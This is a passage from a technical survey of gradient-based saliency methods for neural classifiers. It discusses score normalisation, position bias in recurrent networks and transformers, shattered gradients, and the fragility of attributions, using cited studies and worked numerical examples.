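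Rounding might explain part of this result, although the paper doesn't test for it. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to 1 once the chosen class's logit leads by about 17. Then p(1 − p) evaluates to 0, and the slope of that logit no longer contributes to the gradient. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids this.

It is also possible that g was small in these networks. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's class weights, and a penalty on large weights shrinks that sum. An analyst can check whether g is small in a given classifier by differentiating the average of all its logits. If it is, each logit's gradient is close to the gradient of that logit minus the average logit.

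### Why logit gradients look structured anyway

Saliency maps of photographs often outline the object, which is puzzling if g can be anything. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret treat e^(fᵢ(x)) as a measure of how common the input x is within class i. If the classes are equally common, the softmax formula is then Bayes' rule, and the gradient of a logit shows how to make the input more typical of the class. The choice of g corresponds to how common each input is overall, which a classifier doesn't need to model. They hypothesise that ordinary training happens to bring the distribution implied by the logits close to the real one, so the gradients follow the structure of real images.

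To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version used score matching, a training penalty that is lowest when the gradients of the implied log-density match those of the real data. Another used a penalty that makes the two differ more, and a third penalised large gradients. They then started from random images, followed each network's gradients to raise the logit of a class, and had a separate classifier try to recognise the results.

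| Network | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reverse of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured each network's accuracy. The networks with score matching or the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the network with the reverse penalty kept the least, as the hypothesis predicts. Some networks might tolerate missing pixels better than others, so the team repeated the test on the ordinary network alone, using each of the four networks' gradients to choose the pixels. The ordinary network kept more accuracy when the pixels were chosen by the gradients from score matching or the gradient penalty than when they were chosen by its own.

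That result supports the hypothesis, but it is a problem for anyone who uses a saliency map to explain one particular classifier. The better map came from a different network, so it probably reflected which pixels matter in photographs generally. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that practitioners should avoid logit gradients where they can. They do not explain why ordinary training would bring the two distributions together, or why a plain gradient penalty led to more recognisable generated images than score matching did.

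Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) later revised the explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier point only along the parts of the data that carry information about the class, not along everything that makes an image realistic. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs doesn't have to model a background that is unrelated to the label. They studied gradients of probabilities, which don't depend on g. In their experiments, gradients looked most like real image structure in networks that were moderately resistant to noise. With more resistance, both the resemblance and the accuracy fell. All of this evidence comes from images, and word embeddings may behave differently.

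### What each normalisation rule keeps

After choosing the output and reducing each step's gradient to one score, analysts usually rescale the scores within the sequence. For scores s₁, …, sₙ, four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Formula | (0.01, 0.02, 0.01) | (2, 4, 2) | (2, 400, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of magnitudes | sᵢ / Σ\|sⱼ\| | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.005, 0.99, 0.005 |
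| Min-max | (sᵢ − min) / (max − min) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Z-score | (sᵢ − mean) / standard deviation | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |
| Log, then z-score | z-score of log sᵢ | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |

Every rule gives the first two sequences identical normalised scores, although the raw scores in one are 200 times those in the other. Small changes to any step of the first sequence may barely affect the classifier's output, but the display will still highlight the middle step.

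Dividing each score by the sum of the scores' magnitudes keeps the signs, the zeros and the ratios between steps, and loses only the overall size. The sum uses magnitudes because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel in a plain sum. For example, dividing 5 and −4.9 by their plain sum, 0.1, would give 50 and −49.

Min-max scaling also loses the zero point. It turns scores of −4, 0 and 4 into 0, 0.5 and 1, so the step that most strongly opposes the class looks irrelevant and the irrelevant step looks moderately important. If the analyst differentiates the loss instead, the first step gets 1 and the last gets 0.

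Z-scores also lose the zero point, so a negative z-score means only that a step scored below the average for its sequence, not that it counted against the class. In the table, z-scores can't distinguish a middle step that scored twice as high as its neighbours from one that scored 200 times as high.

Logarithms are useful when a few scores are much larger than the rest. Ordinary z-scores turn 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 into −0.66, −0.64, −0.42 and 1.72, which makes the first three nearly equal. Taking logs first gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) takes logs for this reason before using gradient scores as training weights. However, logs turn equal ratios into equal distances, so the gap between 1 and 10 looks as large as the gap between 100 and 1,000. Logs also need positive scores, so any signs must be removed first.

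The logarithm of zero is undefined, so software adds a small constant ε to each score, and this constant can have a large effect. With ε = 0.00000001, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.41, 0.67 and 0.75. The zero is so far from the other scores that the step scoring 2 barely stands out from the one scoring 1.

A similar constant, ε, prevents division by zero when all the scores are tiny. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) describes how this constant can distort weights for training language models, though the scores there are not gradients. Suppose three steps score 1, 3 and 1 billionths. If ε is a millionth, adding it to each score and dividing by the total gives each step about a third, which hides the differences between them. If ε is a trillionth, the middle step gets 60%, even though its higher score may be numerical noise.

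*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies log(1 + s) to each raw score s, then min-max scaling. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero, but the result depends on the units of the raw scores. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0, 0.50 and 1, but scores of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0.60 and 1. Switching from the logit to the probability could therefore change the normalised scores, even in a classifier with one output.

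### Comparing sequences and models

Normalised scores measure a step's score relative to the other steps in its own sequence. A word with 50% of the total in one review may have had far less effect on the output than a word with 10% in another.

Sequence length also distorts the scores. The average share falls from 5% in a 20-word sentence to 0.5% in a 200-word review. Z-scores can instead be higher in longer sequences, since the highest possible value among n steps is √(n − 1). If one step scores higher than the others and the others are all equal, its z-score is 1.41 in a sequence of three steps and 14.1 in a sequence of 200.

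These problems can affect programs that split a long text before scoring it. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) shortens prompts by deleting low-scoring words, and scores very long inputs in sentence-sized pieces. Suppose such a program min-max scaled each sentence separately, then ranked all the words together and kept the top two. If the raw scores were (0.01, 0.02, 0.01) in one sentence and (2, 4, 3) in the next, it would keep the word that scored 0.02 and delete the one that scored 3.

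Leaving the scores unnormalised helps when comparing sequences within a single model, provided the scores are gradients of the log-odds, because a slope of −2 then means the same rate of change in every sequence. Gradients of the probability would mix a step's effect with the classifier's confidence.

Even raw gradients are hard to compare between models, because their size depends on the scale of each model's embeddings. It is safer to compare how the steps rank by score, or to remove the same word from both models' inputs and compare the changes in probability.

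### Long steps and short steps

An earlier example showed that summing token scores can favour long steps and averaging them can favour short ones. Dividing the sum by the square root of the length is a compromise. For example, one sentence might be filler, with 100 tokens that score 0.1 each. A second has four tokens that score 2 each, and a third has the same four tokens plus 60 filler tokens.

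| Sentence | Sum | Mean | Sum divided by √length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, 100 tokens | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Four strong tokens | 8 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Four strong tokens and 60 filler tokens | 14 | 0.22 | 1.75 |

The filler has a higher summed score than the four strong tokens because there is so much of it. Adding filler to the same four tokens cuts their mean score by almost 90%. Taking the mean also makes short sentences more likely to rank first by chance, because a single unusual token can dominate the mean of a short sentence but not a long one.

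Published methods differ in how they combine token scores into sentence scores. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages them, while *TokenShapley* (2025) adds them up. Adding suits scores that measure contributions, because a sentence's total is then its share of the change in output, and splitting the sentence in two divides that total between the parts.

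Even when the scores are contributions, the sum over a sentence's words may not equal the score the sentence would get as a single step. Suppose one sentence contains "brilliant" and "superb", another contains "great", and any one of the three words is enough for a positive verdict. Each word's Shapley value is a third of the credit, so the sums are two thirds and one third. But if each sentence counts as one step, each has a Shapley value of one half.

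In *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, Wang, Liu and Ren (2026) add up the absolute token scores in each segment and divide by the square root of its length, to avoid favouring long segments. This only partly succeeds. Absolute scores can't cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to length, whereas the square root is the right correction for random scores whose signs partly cancel. If filler tokens average 0.1 each, 400 of them score 2.0, twice as much as 100. The segments they selected made up about 33% of all segments but 45% of the tokens. They explain this by saying that unimportant segments are often cut short or repetitive, which may be true, but the formula would also favour longer segments.

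If an analyst converts token scores to z-scores before adding them up within each step, most filler tokens get negative scores, and each one lowers the step's total. Combining the token scores first and then normalising the step scores avoids this.

### What to report

Under Sarpong and Commey's checklist, a study should name the exact output it explained, define the step, and state whether the scores are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped or combined. Naming the method is not enough, because software may implement it differently. Lerma and Lucas found software for Grad-CAM, a popular method for images, that differentiates probabilities, although the original method uses logits.

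For classifiers with several classes, a report should also name the class and anything subtracted from its logit. If it differentiates the loss, it should give the label. For normalised scores, it should include the numbers needed to undo the scaling: the sum of magnitudes, the minimum and maximum, or the mean and standard deviation, along with any ε. If steps contain several tokens, it should give their lengths and the rule for combining token scores.

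A sufficient description for a film review might be: "We differentiated the log-odds of 'positive' with respect to each token's embedding, took L2 norms, summed them within each sentence and divided by the total, which was 8." If the total for another review was 0.04, readers would know that identical percentages in the two reviews came from gradients of very different sizes.

Sarpong and Commey recommend the same checks before concluding that two methods disagree. If one method explains a logit and the other a probability, or one scores words and the other sentences, their rankings may differ for that reason alone.

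## How a step's position in the sequence affects its score

Moving a step within a sequence can change its score even when its content stays the same. Position bias is a systematic tendency to score some places higher than others. It can come from the scoring method or from the classifier, which may actually rely more on the first or last steps. In recurrent networks such as the LSTM, early steps often get scores near zero. In transformers that generate text, steps in the middle often score lowest.

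### A product of many factors

A recurrent network reads one step at a time and keeps a running summary h, the hidden state. Each new h depends on the previous one and the current step, and the classifier bases its verdict on the last one. An early step can therefore affect the verdict only by passing through every later summary, and the chain rule gives one factor for each passage:

∂z/∂x_t = ∂z/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_{T−1} · … · ∂h_{t+1}/∂h_t) · ∂h_t/∂x_t

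Here T is the last step. The number of factors in the brackets grows with the distance between step t and the end.

In the simplest case, h_t = 0.9·h_{t−1} + x_t and the logit is h_T, so every factor is 0.9. The slope is 1 for the last step, 0.35 for a step ten places earlier, and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, for a step 50 places earlier. The slope is very sensitive to the factor. Over 50 places, a factor of 0.99 gives a slope of 0.61, and a factor of 1.1 gives a slope of 117.

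The LSTM was an attempt to stop this decay, which also prevents networks from learning from early steps. It has a separate memory c:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory to keep. The input gate i_t sets how much new content c̃_t to add, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory to show. If we ignore the gates' own dependence on earlier steps, the slope of the final memory with respect to the memory at step t is

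f_{t+1} · f_{t+2} · … · f_T

A forget gate that stays at 0.9 gives the same decay as before, and one that stays at 1 gives none.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also conclude that the forget gate controls how much saliency decays, an effect they call vanishing saliency. Their formula overstates the decay because it also multiplies by o_t(1 − tanh²(c_t)) at every step. The memory doesn't pass through the output gate or the tanh between steps, so along this path those factors should apply only once, at the end.

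### Forgotten steps and remembered steps

A vanished gradient can be an accurate score. In the network with a factor of 0.9, deleting a step 50 places from the end changes the logit by only 0.005 times the step's value. The logit barely depends on that step, so the step's sensitivity, contribution and removal effect are all small.

But a network can also preserve a step's effect completely and still have almost no gradient for it. Take h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), with h starting at 0. If the first input is 1 and the next ten are 0, h rises to 0.957 and stays there. If the first input is −1 instead, h ends at −0.957. The first input completely determines the result, yet the gradient of the final h with respect to it is only about 0.00000002, because tanh saturates at every step and, once h has settled, each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17.

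So a low score for an early step has two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the gradient alone which is right. We also need to know whether the network used the step.

### Boxes placed early, in the middle and late

Ismail and colleagues built artificial data to test how a step's position affects its score. Each example had 100 time steps with 100 features each, filled with random noise. Within a box of certain features and time steps, they added 1 to each value for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. The box covered roughly the first 30 time steps, the middle 40 or the last 30.

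The table gives each network's accuracy and a measure of overlap for its saliency maps, where higher is better.

| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, overlap 0.000 | 98.6%, overlap 0.000 | 100%, overlap 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, overlap 0.002 | 100%, overlap 0.001 | 100%, overlap 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, overlap 0.048 | 100%, overlap 0.048 | 100%, overlap 0.045 |
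| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, overlap 0.103 | 100%, overlap 0.124 | 100%, overlap 0.110 |

The result for the LSTM with the early box is weak evidence against gradient saliency, even though it looks like the clearest failure. The network's accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give, so it had learned almost nothing about the box, and a map that leaves the box blank may be faithful. The same is true of three other datasets, with boxes in varying or multiple places, where the LSTM's accuracy was between 49% and 52%.

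Nothing outside the middle box distinguishes the classes, so a network that is right 98.6% of the time must have used the box and retained information from it through about 30 steps of noise. Yet the overlap was still 0.000.

The overlap measure has its own problems. It compares the saliency with the absolute value of the input at every point, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The inputs include all the noise, so a saliency map that marked the box perfectly would not score 1. The measure also depends on the size of the gradients, not just on where they are largest. This matters for the LSTM with max pooling, which takes the highest value of each hidden unit over all time steps. Its overlap was about as low for the late box as for the early one, so distance from the end can't explain the low score.

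A second measure compares the map with the box itself. A perfect map scores 0 and a blank one scores 1. With the middle box, the LSTM's map scored 1.003. Together, the two measures indicate that the map was nearly blank everywhere, rather than having large gradients in the wrong place. Normalising the map would hide how small its gradients were.

### A shorter path to early steps

Ismail and colleagues propose input-cell attention as a remedy. At each time step, a small network assigns weights to all the inputs so far, and the LSTM receives their weighted combination instead of only the current input. This connects the last update directly to the first step, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain. When the team used this attention only in the last ten time steps, saliency lasted longer but still vanished eventually.

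The overlap scores of 0.103, 0.124 and 0.110 show no bias toward late steps. But on the second measure, the new network scored between 0.89 and 0.91, still much closer to the score of a blank map than to that of a perfect one. The remedy also replaces the classifier, so it can't explain an already trained LSTM, which may rely on different steps from the new network.

The team's brain-scan experiment gives better evidence that the ordinary LSTM's scores were misleading. The networks had to identify which task a person was performing in a scanner. Each recording contained the task followed by a rest period, and networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the top-scoring tenth of the ordinary LSTM's inputs came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs that scored highest for the network with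 input-cell attention lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%.

The gradients may still have measured the LSTM's sensitivity correctly, but they don't show that the rest period helped it identify the task.

### The right time but the wrong feature

The early-box experiment included maps from networks that had not learned the task. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy. They combined ten arrangements of informative points with seven kinds of background signal to make 70 datasets, each with 50 time steps and 50 features. They tested the LSTM with and without input-cell attention, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides small filters along the series. They compared ten scoring methods, including the vanilla gradient, with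 randomly shuffled scores.

In one experiment, the top-scoring points were replaced with fresh values from the same background process, so that the altered series still looked normal. For the LSTM, replacing these points reduced accuracy about as fast as replacing random ones. The choice of network had the largest effect on how well the scores matched the informative points, and the scoring methods did not clearly differ.

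Across the benchmark, the methods were better at finding informative time steps than at finding the informative features within them. They tended to give high scores to nearly every feature at an informative time step. The difference is probably not due to chance, because the ten arrangements average about 22 informative time steps out of 50 and about 22 informative features out of 50.

The team did not determine the mathematical cause. For recurrent networks, the chain rule may explain part of it. All the features at time t share the factor ∂z/∂h_t, so when this factor is large, they can all have large slopes. This is less of a problem for an analyst who needs only one score per time step.

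### Temporal saliency rescaling

The 2020 paper uses the methods' relative strength at finding time steps to improve the scores for individual features. Its procedure, temporal saliency rescaling, can be added to any scoring method:

1. Compute the saliency map for the original input.
2. Set all the features at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes across the whole map. This total is the time step's relevance. Repeat for every time step.
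3. At each time step whose relevance exceeds a chosen threshold, do the same for one feature at a time to get the feature's relevance.
4. Multiply the two relevances to get the final score.

For the TCN, combining this procedure with the vanilla gradient raised the area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative box was always in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the box moved between examples. The procedure improved the maps for most methods, but not for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

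This method requires many more gradient calculations. With 50 time steps and 50 features, checking every feature at every time step takes 50 + 50 × 50 = 2,550 maps. If the threshold rules out 90% of the time steps, it takes 300. A faster version masks each time step once and each feature once, which takes 100. An analyst who wants only one score per time step can stop after the second stage.

One weakness is that the procedure measures changes in the saliency map, not in the output. For example, the classifier z = 3x₁ + x₂ has a gradient of (3, 1) at every input, so setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero leaves the map unchanged. Rescaling the vanilla gradient would therefore give both steps a score of zero, even though the output depends on both.

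### Training the network to have clearer gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, change how the network learns. During training, they compute the gradient for each example and replace the features that have low gradients with random values. They then add a penalty to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · D(f(x), f(x̃))

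Here x̃ is the altered example, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ. The network learns to give the same answer without the low-scoring features. Training this way doubles the memory needed to store each batch, and in an image experiment it increased the time per pass through the training data from 24 to 75 seconds.

When the team repeated the test with early, middle and late boxes, an ordinary LSTM did better the later the box came. An LSTM with the new training did about equally well at all three positions. The team reports that no time bias remained.

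Their results on the ten arrangements from the 2020 benchmark are less encouraging. The table shows how far the vanilla gradient's precision and recall were above or below those of shuffled scores. Precision is lower when irrelevant points score highly, and recall is lower when informative points fail to score highly.

| Network | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, guided training | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, guided training |
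|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.017 | 0.019 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| TCN | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.102 | 0.104 |

The LSTM classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly, but the precision of its saliency scores was still worse than random. Removing a preference for late steps doesn't make the scores accurate, because they can be equally poor at every step. The training helped the TCN and the LSTM with input-cell attention, whose gradients were already better than random, but did almost nothing for the transformer.

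The procedure also risks being circular. If early steps have low gradients only because of vanishing saliency, the procedure will randomise them often and may teach the network to ignore them. The low gradients would then be accurate, because the network would have learned to do without those steps.

### Why the middle scores low in transformers

In each layer of a transformer, a token can draw on many others directly, so information doesn't have to pass through one long chain. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) analyses how sensitive the last token is to each input token in transformers that generate text. This sensitivity depends on an attention-weighted sum over all the paths between the two tokens, so it still depends on position.

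In these models, a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. As *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) explains, this favours early tokens, and more so in deeper layers. Suppose there are three tokens, and in each layer every token becomes the average of itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, the last token depends equally on all three. After two layers, the shares of the first, second and third tokens are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, because the first token has also influenced the other two.

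Residual connections favour the last token because they carry its own value forward. In a three-token sequence, if each token keeps half its old value and takes the other half from the average of itself and the tokens before it, the three tokens' shares of the last token's value after two layers are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The middle token has the smallest share even though the model is untrained.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found this U-shape in a real architecture, a 24-layer version of Qwen2 with random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. Removing the position encoding, which marks each token's position, made almost no difference. The U-shape remained after training, but with added spikes. When Chowdhury joined excerpts from different documents, spikes appeared at the boundaries in the trained model but not in the untrained one.

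The spikes are evidence of something the model learned, but the U-shape alone isn't. The same caution applies when gradient weights on the steps of a reasoning trace form a similar U-shape.

A pattern that comes from the architecture can still describe how the trained model behaves. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured the average gradient norm at each position in ten trained language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. Many of the profiles were U-shaped. They then replaced one token's embedding at a time with zeros and measured how much the logit of the predicted token changed. The gradient profiles differed from the profiles of these logit changes by an average of 0.06, on a scale where 1 means moving all the importance from one end of the text to the other.

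Deleting tokens gives almost the same position profile as the gradient, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the models rather than the scoring method. Strengthening or weakening the attention part of every layer by 20% in six models moved the shares of importance at the beginning and end of the text in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons, though four changes were too small to be statistically clear.

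These are averages over many texts, so they don't show that the gradient and deletion agree about the tokens in any one text. The models were also predicting the next word, where recent words matter more than they might in a film review. But content can't explain the whole pattern, because position profiles from four models barely changed when the words were scrambled, with a correlation above 0.99, according to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026).

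### Position bias in text classifiers

BERT has no causal mask, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, studied classifiers built on BERT and its 2024 successor, ModernBERT. They generated sequences of 20 tokens and assigned the labels at random, so neither the tokens nor their positions carried any information about the label. They recorded the position of the top-scoring token in each sequence. If position had no effect on the scores, the top-scoring token would appear at each position equally often.

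Position bias can be measured as the distance from an even spread across positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the vanilla gradient's distance was 0.39 to 0.53 across three datasets, compared with 0.11 to 0.37 for five other methods. For ModernBERT, the vanilla gradient was the most biased method on two datasets, with distances of 0.24 and 0.66, but not on the third, where its distance was 0.05. On one of the datasets, its top scores for ModernBERT were concentrated at the start of the sequence.

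All six methods explained the same trained classifiers, so the classifiers alone can't account for the differences. Kamp and colleagues attribute the extra bias to the method. The classifiers may instead have been more sensitive to small changes at certain positions, a sensitivity the other methods don't measure.

The bias was much smaller on a real task. The team trained classifiers to recognise whether three-sentence texts described causes and effects. They used each text in all six possible sentence orders, so every sentence appeared equally often in each position. The classifiers were almost always right. BERT's top-scoring words came slightly more often from the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. The vanilla gradient was no longer clearly the most biased method.

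### Separating the method from the model

The most direct way to check whether position distorts a step's score is to move the step to different places and compare its gradient at each one with how much the output changes when the step is removed. If both fall as the step moves earlier, the classifier is probably using it less. If only the gradient falls, the score understates how much the classifier still uses the step. The classifier should be accurate at every position tested, since otherwise a low score may mean that it never learned to use the step there.

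Scores can agree when a signal is moved and still be biased by position. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, placed the same signal at the beginning, middle or end of a longer series filled out with noise. They tested integrated gradients and two deletion-style methods, but not the vanilla gradient. With integrated gradients, the LSTM's rankings of the points in the signal agreed well between placements, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.95 over five datasets. The correlations for the TCN and the transformer were 0.03 to 0.32. But the LSTM's rankings agreed largely because its scores were concentrated in the last time steps wherever the signal was.

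Analysts can correct for position by dividing each score by the average score at that position over many sequences. Suppose the last sentence of a film review scores 6 where the average is 6, and a middle sentence scores 2 where the average is 1. The corrected scores are 1 and 2, so the middle sentence now ranks first. This is useful for finding what is unusual about one review. But if reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last sentence, and the classifier has learned to rely on that position, the correction lowers the ranking of the sentence the classifier relied on most.

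## Why gradient scores are noisy and unstable

A gradient score can change a lot when nothing that seems relevant has changed. Scores can be unstable between nearly identical inputs, as when a little sensor noise in a heart recording moves the highest scores to other readings but leaves the prediction the same. They can also be unstable between training runs, so that two copies of a classifier that start from different random weights reach the same accuracy but rank the words of a review differently. Finally, scores can be unstable between neighbouring steps of a single input, where readings a few milliseconds apart get very different values. People usually mean this last kind of instability when they call a saliency map noisy. It is a concern for recordings and photographs but not for text, where adjacent words such as "the" and "brilliant" should get different scores.

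### How the slope can jump while the output hardly moves

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear: its graph consists of flat pieces joined at edges. The gradient is constant within a piece and jumps at an edge, although the output changes continuously there.

The toy classifier has one ReLU and therefore one edge, where x1 and x2 add up to 1. At the input (0.5, 0.49, −0.5), the logit is 3.96 and the gradient is (4, 4, −2). Raising x2 by 0.02 moves the input across the edge. The logit rises only to 4, but the gradient becomes (0, 0, −2), so the scores of two of the three steps drop to zero.

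In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The nearly straight line from an earlier section, with a slightly larger and slower ripple, gives an idea of the result:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x). It falls from 11 at x = 0 to −9 at x = 0.00314, while the output rises by only 0.003.

### Shattered gradients

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of this roughness, examines why very deep networks are hard to train, not why saliency maps look noisy. It uses networks with random weights that take in a single number and have 200 ReLUs in every hidden layer, and computes the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise,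 so the slope at one input did not help predict the slope at the next.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proved that, in a plain network with random weights, the correlation between the slopes at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. The slope is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path counts only if every ReLU along it is active. For a typical pair of inputs, half the ReLUs in each layer are active for either input and a quarter are active for both. So (1/2)^L of the paths count for each input, and (1/4)^L count for both. Only the shared paths contribute to the correlation on average, because the other paths have unrelated random weights. The correlation is therefore (1/4)^L divided by (1/2)^L, which is 1/2^L. With 24 layers, it is about one in 17 million.

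Residual connections slow this decay. In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β scales what each layer adds. For L = 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 1.

Researchers still cite this work to explain noisy saliency maps, as *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) does for weather forecasting, but it only partly supports that explanation. The theorem applies to random weights before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as the network learns. The theorem also concerns typical pairs of inputs, whereas two nearly identical inputs would activate nearly the same ReLUs. The explanation is even less certain for text, because transformers have residual connections and many, including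 BERT, use smooth units instead of ReLUs.

### Small changes to a photograph

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a trained network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by the same small amount. When that amount was 8, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This held for the vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence barely changed.

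A viewer might not notice such a difference. If every highlight moved by one pixel, the overlap could fall close to zero even though the map looked the same. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes altered patches within the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape.

Deliberate changes to the photograph affected the scores much more. The team searched for the change that would alter the scores most while keeping the prediction the same. In one case, they moved the highlight from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

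To explain the results, they use the Hessian H, the table of the output's second derivatives. When an input moves by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ. In the simplest curved model, S = g(w · x), each score changes by the fraction

(w · δ) · g″(w · x) / g′(w · x)

Suppose w has length 1 and its d entries are all the same size. If each input number changes by ε in a random direction, w · δ is about ε, but if the changes match the signs of w, it is ε√d. For a 200-word review in BERT, d is 153,600, so matching the signs makes w · δ about 392 times as large. This growth with d may be why the small pictures in CIFAR-10 were harder to attack than full-size photographs.

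However, the formula gives the same fraction for every input. All the scores grow or shrink together, so their ranking, which the experiment measured, can't change. A small change can reorder the scores only if the model has at least two units with different weights.

The result may well carry over to time series such as heart recordings, because their values can change slightly, as a photograph's can. It doesn't apply directly to text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount.

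### Deleting words one at a time

For text, the closest equivalent is to remove a word that seems unimportant. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) did this repeatedly in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, using a procedure they call input reduction. They scored each word by the dot product of its gradient and its embedding, deleted a low-scoring word, rescored the rest, and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They searched several orders of deletion to find the shortest remaining input.

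They tested models on three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models often needed only one or two words. When the passage question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People could not do the same. When they saw only the reduced question, their score fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 on questions about a passage and from 76 to 41 on questions about an image. When people compared a reduced text with one of the same length made by removing words at random, they preferred each about half the time on most of the tests.

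The rise in confidence is partly to be expected, because the procedure removes the lowest-scoring words first, including those with negative scores, and so tends to delete words that count against the prediction. The search also keeps any wording that preserves the answer, however odd.

Deleting a word can greatly change the scores of the other words even when it hardly affects the output. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, removing a single word that had seemed unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

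The scores in that example came from deleting each word and rerunning the model, not from gradients, so switching from gradients to deletion does not guarantee stable scores. Balestra and colleagues found similar instability in time series when they moved a signal to different places in a longer recording. A transformer's scores from feature ablation, which replaces inputs and uses no gradients, had rank correlations between −0.11 and 0.05 on three datasets.

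Feng and colleagues think the main cause is that the models are overconfident on texts unlike any in their training data. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts, accuracy stayed about the same, and the average length of the shortest reduced questions about a passage rose from 2.3 words to 5.0. For the sentence pairs, it rose only from 1.5 words to 2.2. The three models predate BERT, so the exact lengths are weak evidence about current classifiers.

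### Is the noise real?

The noise may be an artefact that the method adds to a cleaner signal. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents averaging over altered copies of the input as a way to cancel the noise and keep the signal. Alternatively, the function itself may be rough, and the gradient may describe it correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results this way, arguing that the saliency map is right for both photographs and that the network is fragile. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

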